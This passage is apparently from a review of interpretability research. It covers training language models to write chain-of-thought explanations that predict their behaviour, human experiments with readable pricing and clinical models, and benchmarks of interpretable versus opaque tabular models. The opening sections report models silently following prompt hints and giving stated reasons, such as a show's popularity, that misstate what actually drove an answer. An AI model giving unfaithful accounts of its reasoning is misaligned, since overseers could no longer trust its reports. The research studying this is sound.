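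### Training models to write predictive explanations

Developers can also use the simulation test as a training signal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this in repeated rounds:

1. The model answers a question and a changed version of it, writing a chain of thought each time.
2. An observer reads the original question, chain of thought and answer, and predicts the answer to the changed version.
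3. If the observer is wrong, the model rewrites its chain of thought, with up to ten attempts to produce one that leads to a correct prediction.
4. Training makes the successful texts more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely.

In one version, the original question contained a hint and the changed version left it out. The chain of thought should then admit to using the hint when it changed the answer, and not claim to have used it otherwise. Training didn't discourage the model from following hints, only from following them silently. To score both requirements together, Hase and Potts used

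score = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of other answers correctly cleared)

An observer that caught 30 per cent of the influenced answers and cleared 95 per cent of the others would score 53 per cent. One that caught 85 per cent and cleared 92 per cent would score 88 per cent. Training raised the score by a similar amount, about 35 points, for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It worked better than telling the model about the test or having it reason for longer. But when training used only hints in favour of an option, the improvement didn't extend to hints against one.

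In the other version, a language model wrote related questions without hints, for example by replacing "most" with "least". Hase and Potts kept only the questions where the observer and the model being predicted disagreed about the correct answer, so the observer couldn't predict the model's answer just by solving the question. On these questions, training raised accuracy by only about 2 points. The model had learned to report one familiar kind of influence, but evidently not to describe its reasoning in general.

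Karvonen and colleagues trained their two Qwen models on tens of thousands of reports about what had caused each model's unexpected behaviour. The resulting explanations helped weak observers but made strong observers less accurate than if they had relied on their own reading of the conversation. The explanations gave specific causes in confident language but were often wrong.

Training worked better when the models only had to say whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both models then predicted their own behaviour about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 could from the same conversation. They also got better at judging whether a hint had changed their answer, although the training data hadn't targeted hints. However, someone has to think of the right edit before asking, and anyone who can run the model could instead make the edit and see what happens.

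### Does good prediction show faithfulness or only consistency?

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. But an explanation can help with prediction without being faithful, as their experiment with swapped explanations shows. Explanations from other model families provided about nine-tenths of the gain in prediction, even though a Claude model's explanation doesn't report what happened inside a Gemini model. Models that learned from similar text may share tendencies, such as giving weight to a patient's blood sugar, that any of them could describe in an explanation.

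A gain shows some consistency between a model's stated reasons and its other answers. The model answered the second question without seeing its explanation of the first, so it wasn't just adjusting its answer to match. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know how a model will treat similar cases, and Hong and Roth claim no more than this. Mayne and colleagues add that the models they tested had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and that it is unknown whether the results would hold for a model that did.

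A wrong prediction doesn't always show that an explanation was unfaithful. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, which leads a reader to predict it will answer that pigs can. If it answers that they can't, it may have applied its stated rule correctly but wrongly classified pigs as non-omnivores. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) similarly argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it never mentions a hint in the prompt.

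Even so, one well-chosen test can rule out a stated reason that has passed many others. Karvonen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. Replacing the show with an obscure one might well have changed the choice and made the explanation seem right. But the show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, though its popularity hadn't changed.

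## Do people make better decisions when they can see how a model works?

People who can predict a model's output may still use it badly. Suppose a model prices apartments partly by adding a large fixed amount for each bathroom. A buyer who knows this can predict the model's price for a tiny apartment with three bathrooms and still accept it, even though it is far too high. Researchers therefore need to measure separately whether people can predict a model's output, whether they follow it when it is right, and whether they notice when it is wrong.

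### Pricing apartments with and without the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured all three in four experiments with 3,800 online workers. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. The workers estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with help from a model. Its simpler version used two features:

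price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

The other version kept these weights and added six more features, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Both versions gave the same rounded price for each ordinary apartment in the test. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw the model as a black box. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. Any difference between the groups must therefore have come from how the researchers presented the model.

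The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Participants practiced on ten apartments, learning the true prices, and then estimated the prices of twelve new ones. For each new apartment, participants with a model first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate. The table shows average results, in thousands of dollars, for the first ten new apartments, which were ordinary.

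| What participants saw | Error in predicting the model | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | 132 | 155 | 233 |
| Eight features, weights visible | 261 | 164 | 248 |
| Two features, weights hidden | 206 | 144 | 232 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | 239 | 151 | 234 |
| No model | – | – | 331 |

People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at predicting the model's prices. But they followed those prices about as closely as people with the eight-feature black box, and the small difference could easily be chance (p = 0.5). Every group would have done better on average by copying the model's prices, which were off by an average of about 180,000 dollars on these apartments.

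Having a model mattered far more than seeing inside it. Every version reduced people's errors by at least a quarter, while the largest difference between versions was 16,000 dollars, or roughly 1 per cent of the average price. People who saw the two-feature formula said they were more confident in the model than people with the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their estimates didn't reflect this extra confidence, and the difference did not appear reliably in the second experiment.

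### When the model was badly wrong

The last two apartments exploited the large weight on bathrooms. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature formula gives

350,000 × 3 + 1,000 × 726 − 260,000 = 1,516,000

With one bathroom, the model would predict $816,000. The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no true price, but two more bathrooms in such a small space seem unlikely to add $700,000.

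The groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. People who could see the model's weights gave estimates closer to its inflated price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected the opposite, because the weights show why the price is so high.

The other unusual apartment was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that sold for $649,000, while the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. The groups did not differ reliably in how far they moved from the model's price. But people who saw the weights made larger errors in their own estimates than people who didn't, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

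The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case the workers had been unfamiliar with New York prices. The results were much the same. People's predictions of the two-feature formula's output were off by an average of 12,000 dollars, compared with 20,000 to 26,000 for the other versions. On ordinary apartments, all four groups' estimates differed from the model's by 14,000 to 16,000 dollars. As before, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price for the apartment with three bathrooms.

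### Making an estimate before seeing the model

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they saw any model. They then went through the apartments again with the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

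If someone first estimates a price of 1.0 million, sees the model's prediction of 1.5 million and settles on 1.3 million, their weight of advice is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. It would be 0 if they ignored the model and 1 if they adopted its prediction.

The average was 0.64 for both versions with visible weights, 0.60 for the eight-feature black box and 0.55 for the two-feature one. The planned comparison, between the two-feature version with visible weights and the eight-feature black box, showed no reliable difference. An appendix analysis that pools the two model sizes suggests that visible weights made people rely on the model more (p = 0.001). But the same kind of analysis in the first experiment suggests the opposite, because people who saw the weights ended up about $12,000 further from the model's predictions on ordinary apartments. It seems safest to conclude that visible weights have no consistent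 effect on how closely people follow a model.

In this experiment, people who saw the weights corrected the inflated prices of unusual apartments about as well as people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons why people who saw the weights had done worse in the earlier experiments.

One possible explanation is information overload. People busy reading a formula may not have noticed that the apartment was odd. In the third experiment, participants had already looked at every apartment with no model to distract them.

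The other was anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's output still on the screen. Those who knew the formula had correctly guessed that the output would be very high, while those with a black box had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout. In the third experiment, the number on the screen was instead each person's own first estimate.

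### Flagging the unusual cases

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step, which might have acted as an anchor. Everyone used the two-feature model, with its weights either visible or hidden. Half of the participants also saw a message saying that certain apartments had unusual layouts and might be outliers. The table gives the average estimates, in millions of dollars, for two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

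| | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Model's price | 1.52 | 1.14 |
| Weights visible, no message | 1.43 | 1.03 |
| Weights hidden, no message | 1.32 | 0.92 |
| Weights visible, message | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Weights hidden, message | 1.27 | 0.84 |

Without the message, people who saw the weights still corrected the price of each apartment by about 110,000 dollars less than people who didn't. Anchoring on a guess can't explain this, because nobody had made one. With the message, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment and was no longer statistically significant for the smaller one (p = 0.10).

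These results fit the overload explanation but don't prove it, since the researchers didn't record what people looked at. A formula might also make a bad price look justified, because the reader can check each step of the sum and find it correct. A warning, or making one's own estimate first, would help against that too. The first two experiments give some further support for overload, because people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model and at estimating prices.

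People who saw the message still gave the larger apartment an average price of $1.27 million, far above the $816,000 that the same formula gives with one bathroom.

### Do the results apply to professionals?

The workers were laypeople who received a flat payment, and the model was a simple sum. An estate agent might notice the three bathrooms immediately. Professionals also often know facts that a model leaves out. Psychologists call this the broken-leg problem, after a model that predicts people's weekly trips to the cinema very well but should be ignored for someone who has just broken a leg. Seeing which facts a model uses might help an expert recognise such a case, but a layperson may not know which missing facts matter.

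A proper test would have professionals use the same predictions with and without seeing how the model works. Most of the recent studies compare having an AI system with having none, so they can't separate the benefit of a readable model from the benefit of its predictions.

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024), on which Rudin also worked, reports a substantial improvement when clinicians used an interpretable model to classify recordings of brain activity from intensive-care patients. According to the magazine Lab Manager, eight medical professionals sorted 100 recordings into six categories, and their accuracy rose from 47 per cent without the model to 71 per cent with it. The news service 2 Minute Medicine adds that the researchers randomly divided the clinicians into two groups, which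 used the model at different stages two weeks apart, and that every clinician did better with it.

That is a large gain for clinicians doing their own kind of work, but they might have gained as much by copying the answers of an equally accurate black box. Lab Manager reports that they also did better than people using a similar black box, but that comparison comes from an earlier study, so differences between the participants or the recordings could explain the result.

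A simple risk score did not measurably help judges make better decisions in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The score uses a defendant's age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns it into a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the person without a deposit. Judges received the recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random.

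Judges who require bail never learn what the person would have done if released without it. But because cases were randomly assigned, the share of people who would have offended if released without bail should be the same in both sets of decisions. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference in mistakes between the two sets from what happened to the people whom judges did release without bail.

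Judges' decisions matched the score's recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases when they hadn't seen it and 75.5 per cent when they had, but their rate of wrong decisions did not change. Following the score more often wouldn't necessarily have helped, since the score alone tended to do worse than the judges, mainly by recommending bail for people who would not have offended. The trial didn't vary how much of the calculation judges could see, so it shows only that a score with few inputs doesn't automatically improve decisions. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the wider evidence and concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

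### Explanations, confidence and mistakes in the clinic

Several studies show how clinicians react when they see reasons for a model's output, though the studies used opaque models with added explanations rather than inherently interpretable ones.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called AICare with 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians, who assessed patients with and without it. AICare charts how a patient's risk changes over time and lists the measurements that most influenced a neural network's prediction. With AICare, the clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence in their diagnoses, but their accuracy was about the same. Hong and Roth's volunteers also gained more confidence than accuracy from a language model's explanations. With only 16 clinicians, the AICare study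 could have missed a modest change in accuracy.

Senior clinicians explored the data more, used it to challenge the system's reasoning, and took slightly longer. Junior clinicians interacted with it less and mostly used it to organise their own analysis. If this pattern is general, less experienced users are the least likely to look for mistakes, even though they probably need the most help spotting them.

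More explanation can also make diagnoses less accurate. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), clinicians diagnosed breast cancer more accurately with any of four versions of an AI system than without one. But their accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower with the third and fourth versions, which included more explanation, than with the first.

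Few of these studies report separately what happened when the AI was wrong. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) does. Physicians were right 70 per cent of the time with its retrieval method and 45 per cent with no AI. When the AI was wrong, they did about as well as they had without it. This suggests that the AI's errors did not mislead them, but the comparison is difficult to interpret because the cases the AI gets wrong may be harder for everyone.

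### Choosing a model to suit each user

If people differ in what they find readable, a developer could give each person a different model. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, tried this with generalized additive models, which add up one curve for each feature. They trained 92 models from a Rashomon set, a group of models that predict almost equally well, to predict demand for rental bikes. Some left out a feature or used smoother curves, while others included more pairs of features.

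The study had 108 participants with at least two years of management experience. They rated how helpful different versions of a model were for drawing conclusions about the business. For 53 of them, a program used the ratings to choose which version to show next, balancing versions similar to those the person had rated highly with versions it had less data on. It then gave each person the version that seemed to suit them best. The other 55 received a random version. Everyone wrote five business insights based on the version they received.

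The program settled on 44 different versions for the 53 people. Rosenberger and colleagues take this as evidence that people have distinct needs, but the count is weak evidence because choosing at random from 92 versions would produce about 40 different ones on average. Their better evidence is that individuals often rated a particular setting consistently, while others consistently disagreed with them.

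Personalised models did not lead to better insights. The insights scored an average of 1.82 out of 6 with a personalised model and 1.88 with a random one, and the groups found their models almost equally useful. The models may all have been easy enough to understand already, as they had at most five features. Many of the insights also only described the curves. Nobody had to spot a bad prediction, so the study did not test whether a personalised model makes errors easier to catch.

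### What an interface needs to add

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that an interface should warn people about unusual cases, ask for their own estimate before showing the model's, and hide the model's workings until they ask to see them. Their fourth experiment supports the warning, and their third supports asking for an estimate first. But in the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model at all, which is rarely practical in a clinic or a bank. None of the four experiments tested hiding the workings until people ask.

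A warning about unusual cases would miss some serious errors. The pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma was wrong about a common condition, so a program that looks for odd combinations of facts would not have flagged them for having asthma. Someone has to find that kind of error by studying the model before anyone uses it.

Readable models are well suited to a deliberate search for flaws. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the unusual apartments in their study after seeing from the weights that the model added $350,000 to its estimate for a bathroom, however small the apartment was. Participants saw the same formula, but they had to estimate a price and had no particular reason to look for a flaw.

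An interface could show users what such a review finds when they reach a case it applies to. For the apartment with three bathrooms, it might show that the bathrooms account for $1.05 million of the price and warn that the model is unreliable when a small apartment has several. A doctor using the pneumonia model could see a similar warning whenever a patient had asthma. To test whether these warnings work, researchers would need to include cases where the model is wrong, without telling the professionals which ones, and count how many they correct.

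## Does interpretability cost accuracy?

A lender who replaces a large network with a rule that fits on a page might expect to make more wrong decisions. One version of that expectation is true by definition, because the readable models are a subset of all the models the lender could train. The lowest training error among the readable models can therefore equal the lowest among all the models, but it can't be lower.

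But the lender cares about new applicants, and for them the restriction can help. Write R(g) for the error of a model g on new cases, ĝ for the readable model that training picks, and g* for the most accurate readable model there is. Then

R(ĝ) = R(g*) + [R(ĝ) − R(g*)]

The bracket is the extra error from choosing a model using limited data. The same equation holds for F. Moving from F to G can raise the first term, but it usually shrinks the bracket, because with fewer models to choose from, training is less likely to pick one that fits accidents in the data. Suppose the best model of any kind would misjudge 20 per cent of new applicants and the best readable one 21 per cent. With 500 past loans, training might pick an opaque model that misjudges 24 per cent and a readable one that misjudges 22 per cent. With 500,000 loans, the opaque model might be more accurate. The answer therefore depends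 on the data and the training method, and no general proof settles it.

### Breiman's dilemma and DARPA's chart

The statistician Leo Breiman made the classic statement of this dispute in a 2001 paper known as "Two Cultures". He contrasted statisticians who write down a simple equation for how nature produced the data with people who use whatever algorithm predicts best. Breiman preferred the algorithms but thought they were harder to understand, writing that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma.

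DARPA, the American defence research agency, later charted the same idea for its programme on explainable AI. The chart shows neural networks as the most accurate and hardest to explain, and decision trees as the least accurate and easiest to explain. Rudin objected in her 2018 paper that the chart had no real data behind it. She also objected to comparing the latest neural networks with tree-building software from 1984.

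Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, similarly argues that Breiman's B grade applies to CART, the greedy program he helped write, and not to decision trees in general. She suspects that his only other simple models were linear. A linear model has to change its score by the same amount for every year of age, whereas the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. A generalized additive model can follow that curve, and people can still read the model.

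Comparisons on a fixed dataset also can't measure how much accuracy improves when people read a model and use what they learn to correct the data or refine the problem. From 2007, Rudin's team tried to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using notes typed by dispatchers and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could read the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem, which Rudin says made the predictions more accurate overall. This is one project, described by the person who led it, and nobody knows what the engineers would have noticed with an opaque model and post-hoc explanations.

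Rudin's best-known example is recidivism prediction, where the three-rule lists from CORELS were about as accurate as COMPAS. This is a good reason not to use COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about opaque models in general, because COMPAS is one commercial product and other opaque models might be more accurate.

### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin's main argument starts from Breiman's observation that many different models often have about the same error on a dataset. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. He was warning statisticians that two of them could fit different equations to the same data, find that both pass the usual tests, and reach different conclusions about how nature works.

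The Rashomon set makes the idea exact:

Rashomon set = all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ

L is the training error, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest training error, and θ is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. If the best tree gets 20 per cent of cases wrong and θ is 1 percentage point, the set contains every tree that gets at most 21 per cent wrong.

In 2022, Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr set out an argument for expecting a simple model in a large Rashomon set. In outline, it goes like this:

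1. Suppose the set is large enough to contain a ball of functions, meaning some model c and every function within a distance δ of it.
2. Suppose also that every function in F has a simple function within a distance δ.
3. Then c has a simple neighbour inside the ball. The whole ball lies in the Rashomon set, so this neighbour is nearly as accurate as the best model.

If several balls fit into the set without overlapping, each contains a simple model of its own.

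For example, suppose the estimated risk of reoffending falls steadily from 60 per cent at age 18 to 10 per cent at age 70. If we divide this range of risk into five bands of 10 percentage points and give everyone in a band its middle value, we get a five-step curve that is never more than 5 points from the original. If every curve that close to the original predicts almost as well, the five-step curve does too, and a court could print it as five lines.

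A large Rashomon set doesn't guarantee the second condition, though. For example, a machine might run only when an even number of its ten switches are on, with all 1,024 settings equally common. Knowing the positions of nine switches doesn't help predict whether the machine runs, so an exact decision tree needs 1,023 questions. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, a model can be wrong about any ten settings and still be in the set. More than 10²³ functions meet that standard, but a tree for any of them would need over 1,000 questions, so the set contains no small trees.

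A person could easily follow the switch rule by counting the switches. It looks complex because the trees can test only one switch at a time. The developer would have to think of including the count as an input, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

Real records probably seldom look like the ten switches, but somebody has to check this for each dataset. A simpler model also isn't always one that people can read. Rudin's illustration uses polynomials, where simpler means a lower degree, but a cubic polynomial in thirty variables is unreadable even if the alternative has degree six. The tolerance can also matter in practice, since 1 percentage point on 100,000 loan applications is 1,000 more wrong decisions.

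Even if a simple model exists, it may be hard to find. Rudin says programs can now list every good sparse tree for a given dataset, but exact searches are still difficult with deep trees and many features.

### What noise changes

Rudin's explanation for large Rashomon sets is noise, which here means that people with identical records can have different outcomes. A short calculation shows one way this works. Suppose chance reverses the outcome in a fraction η of cases, whatever the record says. A model that knew the underlying pattern perfectly would still be wrong in a fraction η of cases. If another model departs from the pattern in a fraction d of cases, its error is

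(1 − d) × η + d × (1 − η) = η + d × (1 − 2η)

Without noise, a model that departs from the pattern in 10 per cent of cases loses 10 percentage points of accuracy. If the noise rate η is 0.3, it loses only 4 points. The same tolerance for lost accuracy therefore allows models that depart from the pattern much more often, and some of those may be simple.

In Rudin's account, noise makes complex models generalise worse, so the person training the model sees poor results on test data and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. A larger share of the models in that smaller class perform about equally well, and even simpler models can approximate them.

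Whether interpretability reduces accuracy depends on how much data the user has. Noise averages out over enough cases, so someone with ten million records may have no reason to switch from complex models to simpler ones. Noise reduces how much accuracy a model loses on average by departing from the underlying pattern, but it doesn't make the pattern itself simpler. That average also doesn't show how individuals are affected. Two equally accurate models can disagree about many applicants, so a lender's choice between them may decide whether a particular person gets a loan.

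Rudin does not claim that the argument covers images and text. Whether a photograph contains a chair is not a matter of chance, so the label has almost no noise, and she acknowledges that very complex networks dominate such problems. The condition about simple neighbours also looks doubtful, because a short rule about pixels is unlikely to come close to a good image classifier.

These two difficulties can occur separately. Predicting whether a patient with a clear scan will develop cancer within five years is a noisy problem, but it is hard to imagine a short rule about pixels that could do it. Readable image models instead use a neural network for part of the task. ProtoPNet and concept bottlenecks were at least as accurate as opaque networks in some tests and several percentage points less accurate in others.

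### Additive models on a benchmark

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) provides much better evidence than a chart for tables of named facts. The researchers selected 51 of 1,053 datasets from earlier research, keeping those that represented real prediction tasks and met their standards. They compared 16 methods, mostly opaque, such as neural networks and large collections of trees. The main readable competitor was the explainable boosting machine, which adds up a curve for each feature and a grid for some pairs of features. For most methods, the researchers tried the default settings and 200 random ones, then combined the models that worked best together.

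They ranked the results with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated method will do better on a dataset:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

RealMLP, a neural network, had the highest rating at 1,569, and the explainable boosting machine had 1,292. A gap of 400 points means that the higher-rated model wins about 91 per cent of the time. The gap of 277 implies that RealMLP would beat the explainable boosting machine on about 83 per cent of datasets.

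An Elo rating counts a tiny win the same as a large one, so Erickson and colleagues also report what they call improvability:

improvability = (model's error − lowest error by any method) / model's error

They calculate this for each dataset and take the average. On average, the best method on each dataset had an error 14.4 per cent lower than the explainable boosting machine's. RealMLP wasn't the best method on every dataset either, so it also had a gap, of 6.4 per cent. The figure for a tuned random forest, the opaque method that Breiman introduced, was 14.9 per cent. On this benchmark, the explainable boosting machine, a modern additive model, slightly outperformed the kind of algorithm he had in mind when he wrote that accuracy requires complexity. Linear models did much worse, at 30.6 per cent.

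The 14.4 per cent came from a weighted combination of explainable boosting machines, which would be harder to read than a single machine. The single best setting gave 15.0 per cent, so the combination added little. Each result still averaged eight models trained on different parts of the data.

### What the ranks mean in errors

The table shows eight of the 51 datasets. For the first six, the measure is AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random case with the outcome than to a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For the last two, the measure is root-mean-square error, so lower is better. The last column gives the best result by any single kind of model after tuning and combining.

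| Prediction | Linear | Explainable boosting machine | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donors returning | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.756 |
| German credit risk | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Credit-card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Response to a bank's marketing | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.766 |
| Customers leaving a company | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.931 |
| Airline customers' satisfaction | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
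| Strength of concrete (error) | 8.15 | 4.37 | 4.12 |
| Noise from an aerofoil (error) | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.07 |

In predicting credit-card default, the readable model's AUC is 0.004 lower than the best model's. Given 1,000 pairs of customers, each with one who defaulted and one who didn't, the best model would correctly rank the defaulter as riskier in about four more pairs. A bank with millions of cards might want that improvement, though a customer who was refused credit would probably prefer a model whose reasons she could dispute.

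For blood donors, even the linear model scored within 0.001 of the best method. But the blood donor and German credit datasets are small, and each method's score varied by about 0.02 to 0.03 between splits of the data, so the differences in those two rows mean little.

These results mostly fit Rudin's argument about noise. In the first four rows no method predicts very well, which suggests a lot of noise, and the additive model is close to the best. The aerofoil data come from physical measurements, where identical conditions should give nearly identical results, and the best method's error was about 44 per cent lower than the additive model's. But the concrete data are measurements too, and there the difference was only 6 per cent. So when there is little noise, a complex model can be more accurate, but it is much more accurate only if the pattern in the data is too complicated for curves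 and pairs.

A few datasets that every good method predicts almost perfectly can raise the average improvability a great deal, even though the absolute differences on them are small. In the table, the additive model's error (1 minus its AUC) on the airline data was 0.014 and the best was 0.005, an improvability of about 64 per cent. On the credit card data, the errors were 0.216 and 0.212, an improvability of about 2 per cent.

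### Models that arrive already trained

The leading opaque methods have changed since that benchmark appeared, and now include tabular foundation models. These are large networks that developers train in advance, usually on huge numbers of artificial tables. The user gives the model the training records and the new cases together, and it predicts the outcomes of the new cases without further training. One such model, *TabPFN-3.5*, has about 220 million parameters. The user gets no fitted rule or curve to inspect, and each prediction can depend on every record supplied.

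Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports first place among 89 methods on TabArena, using a mode that spends extra computation on each prediction. Prior Labs develops the model, and one of TabArena's founders is affiliated with the company. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, who developed a competing model, reproduce the full leaderboard as it stood in October 2026. That version doesn't list the mode with extra computation, and it puts the ordinary TabPFN-3.5 fourth. Some of its results, with tuned and combined versions where these exist, are:

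| Method | Type | Improvability | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 4.4% | 95% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 7.6% | 92% |
| LightGBM | Many trees added together | 17.1% | 62% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive | 20.6% | 45% |
| APLR | Additive, with piecewise-linear terms | 22.3% | 37% |
| Random forest | Many trees averaged | 22.7% | 36% |
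| Linear model | Weighted sum | 33.8% | 19% |

The explainable boosting machine came 58th of 99 entries, many of which were different versions of the same method. Its Elo rating here isn't comparable with the earlier 1,292, because the ratings depend on which methods are included. Its improvability rose from 14.4 to 20.6 per cent, but that doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse. The figure presumably rose because stronger methods were added, which reduced the lowest error on many datasets.

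The additive model is still fairly close to LightGBM, which many companies use, so a company that replaced LightGBM with it would often lose little accuracy. The gap to the foundation models is much larger, and it varies with the task. The additive model won 48 per cent of its comparisons when predicting categories but only 34 per cent when predicting quantities. Linear models won 25 and 3 per cent respectively.

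Rudin wrote in 2025 that very complex networks had made no progress on many noisy problems and couldn't, because of the Rashomon effect, but a study of lending suggests that this was too strong. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets about loan default and 27 methods on seven datasets about the losses that follow. Two foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the strongest average results. Their advantage was largest when there were few records or when very few borrowers defaulted. A higher average rank can still reflect small differences in error, as the credit-card figures show. Baesens and colleagues also cite several studies in which readable credit models lost little accuracy.

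Rudin's account of training seems to assume that a model learns only from the user's own dataset. She describes a user who has to choose a simpler class of models because noisy data can't support a complex one. A foundation model also uses what it learned from other tables, which may explain how it can do well on small datasets without being simpler. Rudin's argument about balls of functions could still hold. If a simple function lies close enough to the foundation model's predictions, a developer might find it by training a readable model to imitate the foundation model. This is worth testing to see how much of the accuracy gap it closes.

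Foundation models may also do less well on some noisy problems. Before training their model, Cheng and colleagues discard artificial tables whose outcomes are too hard to predict. They acknowledge that many real datasets resemble the discarded tables and that their model may do worse on those datasets as a result.

TabArena also leaves out data that need a non-random split, such as records used to predict a later year from earlier ones. A newer benchmark, BeyondArena, includes such tasks, along with predictions for groups absent from training, such as a new hospital. But the 41 entries that Cheng and colleagues list for it include linear models and no additive ones, so it is unclear whether the additive model's shortfall in accuracy would grow or shrink when conditions change after training, as they do for most lenders and hospitals.

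### Which restriction costs what

"Interpretable" covers several restrictions, and some reduce accuracy more than others. In the credit-card data, replacing the linear model's straight lines with curves and adding a few pairwise interactions raised the AUC from 0.745 to 0.784, and dropping the additive form raised it only to 0.788. In the data on customers leaving a company, the same steps gave AUCs of 0.816, 0.924 and 0.931. In both cases, most of the linear model's loss in accuracy came from its straight lines. That supports Rudin's view that Breiman underrated simple models because he had linear ones in mind. The aerofoil data show that the additive form can also reduce accuracy considerably.

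An explainable boosting machine isn't necessarily sparse. For credit-card default, it can have a curve for each of 23 facts as well as grids for pairs of facts, too many for most people to add up by hand. TabArena includes no single decision trees, rule lists or point scores, so it provides very little evidence about models small enough for a person to simulate. Rudin says that very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes on most noisy tables, and that point scores can do so in many applications if a program optimises them properly. Much of the work she cites for this is by her own group, which also developed the programs. An independent comparison of small models with the new foundation models would be a much harder test.

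A concept bottleneck lets only the values of named concepts reach the final step. How much accuracy this loses depends mostly on whether those concepts cover the information relevant to the prediction. Adding a missing concept can raise accuracy, but it also gives the user one more value to check. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knee X-rays, perhaps because its concepts were the ones radiologists use for grading.

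These drawbacks are justified only if people understand the restricted model better. Andrew Bell and colleagues (2022) tested this in *It's Just Not That Simple*, using two real public-policy problems. They measured how well people could anticipate each model's output and identify its most important feature, and asked people how well they thought they understood it. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. But people didn't understand the supposedly interpretable models any better than black boxes that came with explanations, and the researchers suggest that extra information about a model may confuse people. This agrees with the results when people tried to run small models by hand or to price apartments with the formula in view. A developer can therefore give up accuracy for a simpler form without improving people's understanding of the model.

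People can choose a model for a particular task without settling the general dispute. A lender, for example, can train a foundation model, LightGBM, an explainable boosting machine with every feature, and another limited to five features, then test all four on the same later loans. The difference between the two boosting machines shows how much accuracy is lost by using fewer features, and the difference between the full one and the best opaque model shows roughly how much is lost by using an additive model. If both differences are small, the lender has little reason to use the opaque model. If the opaque model is clearly better, the lender can examine the loans that only the opaque model judged correctly, looking for a fact or combination of facts to add to the readable model.
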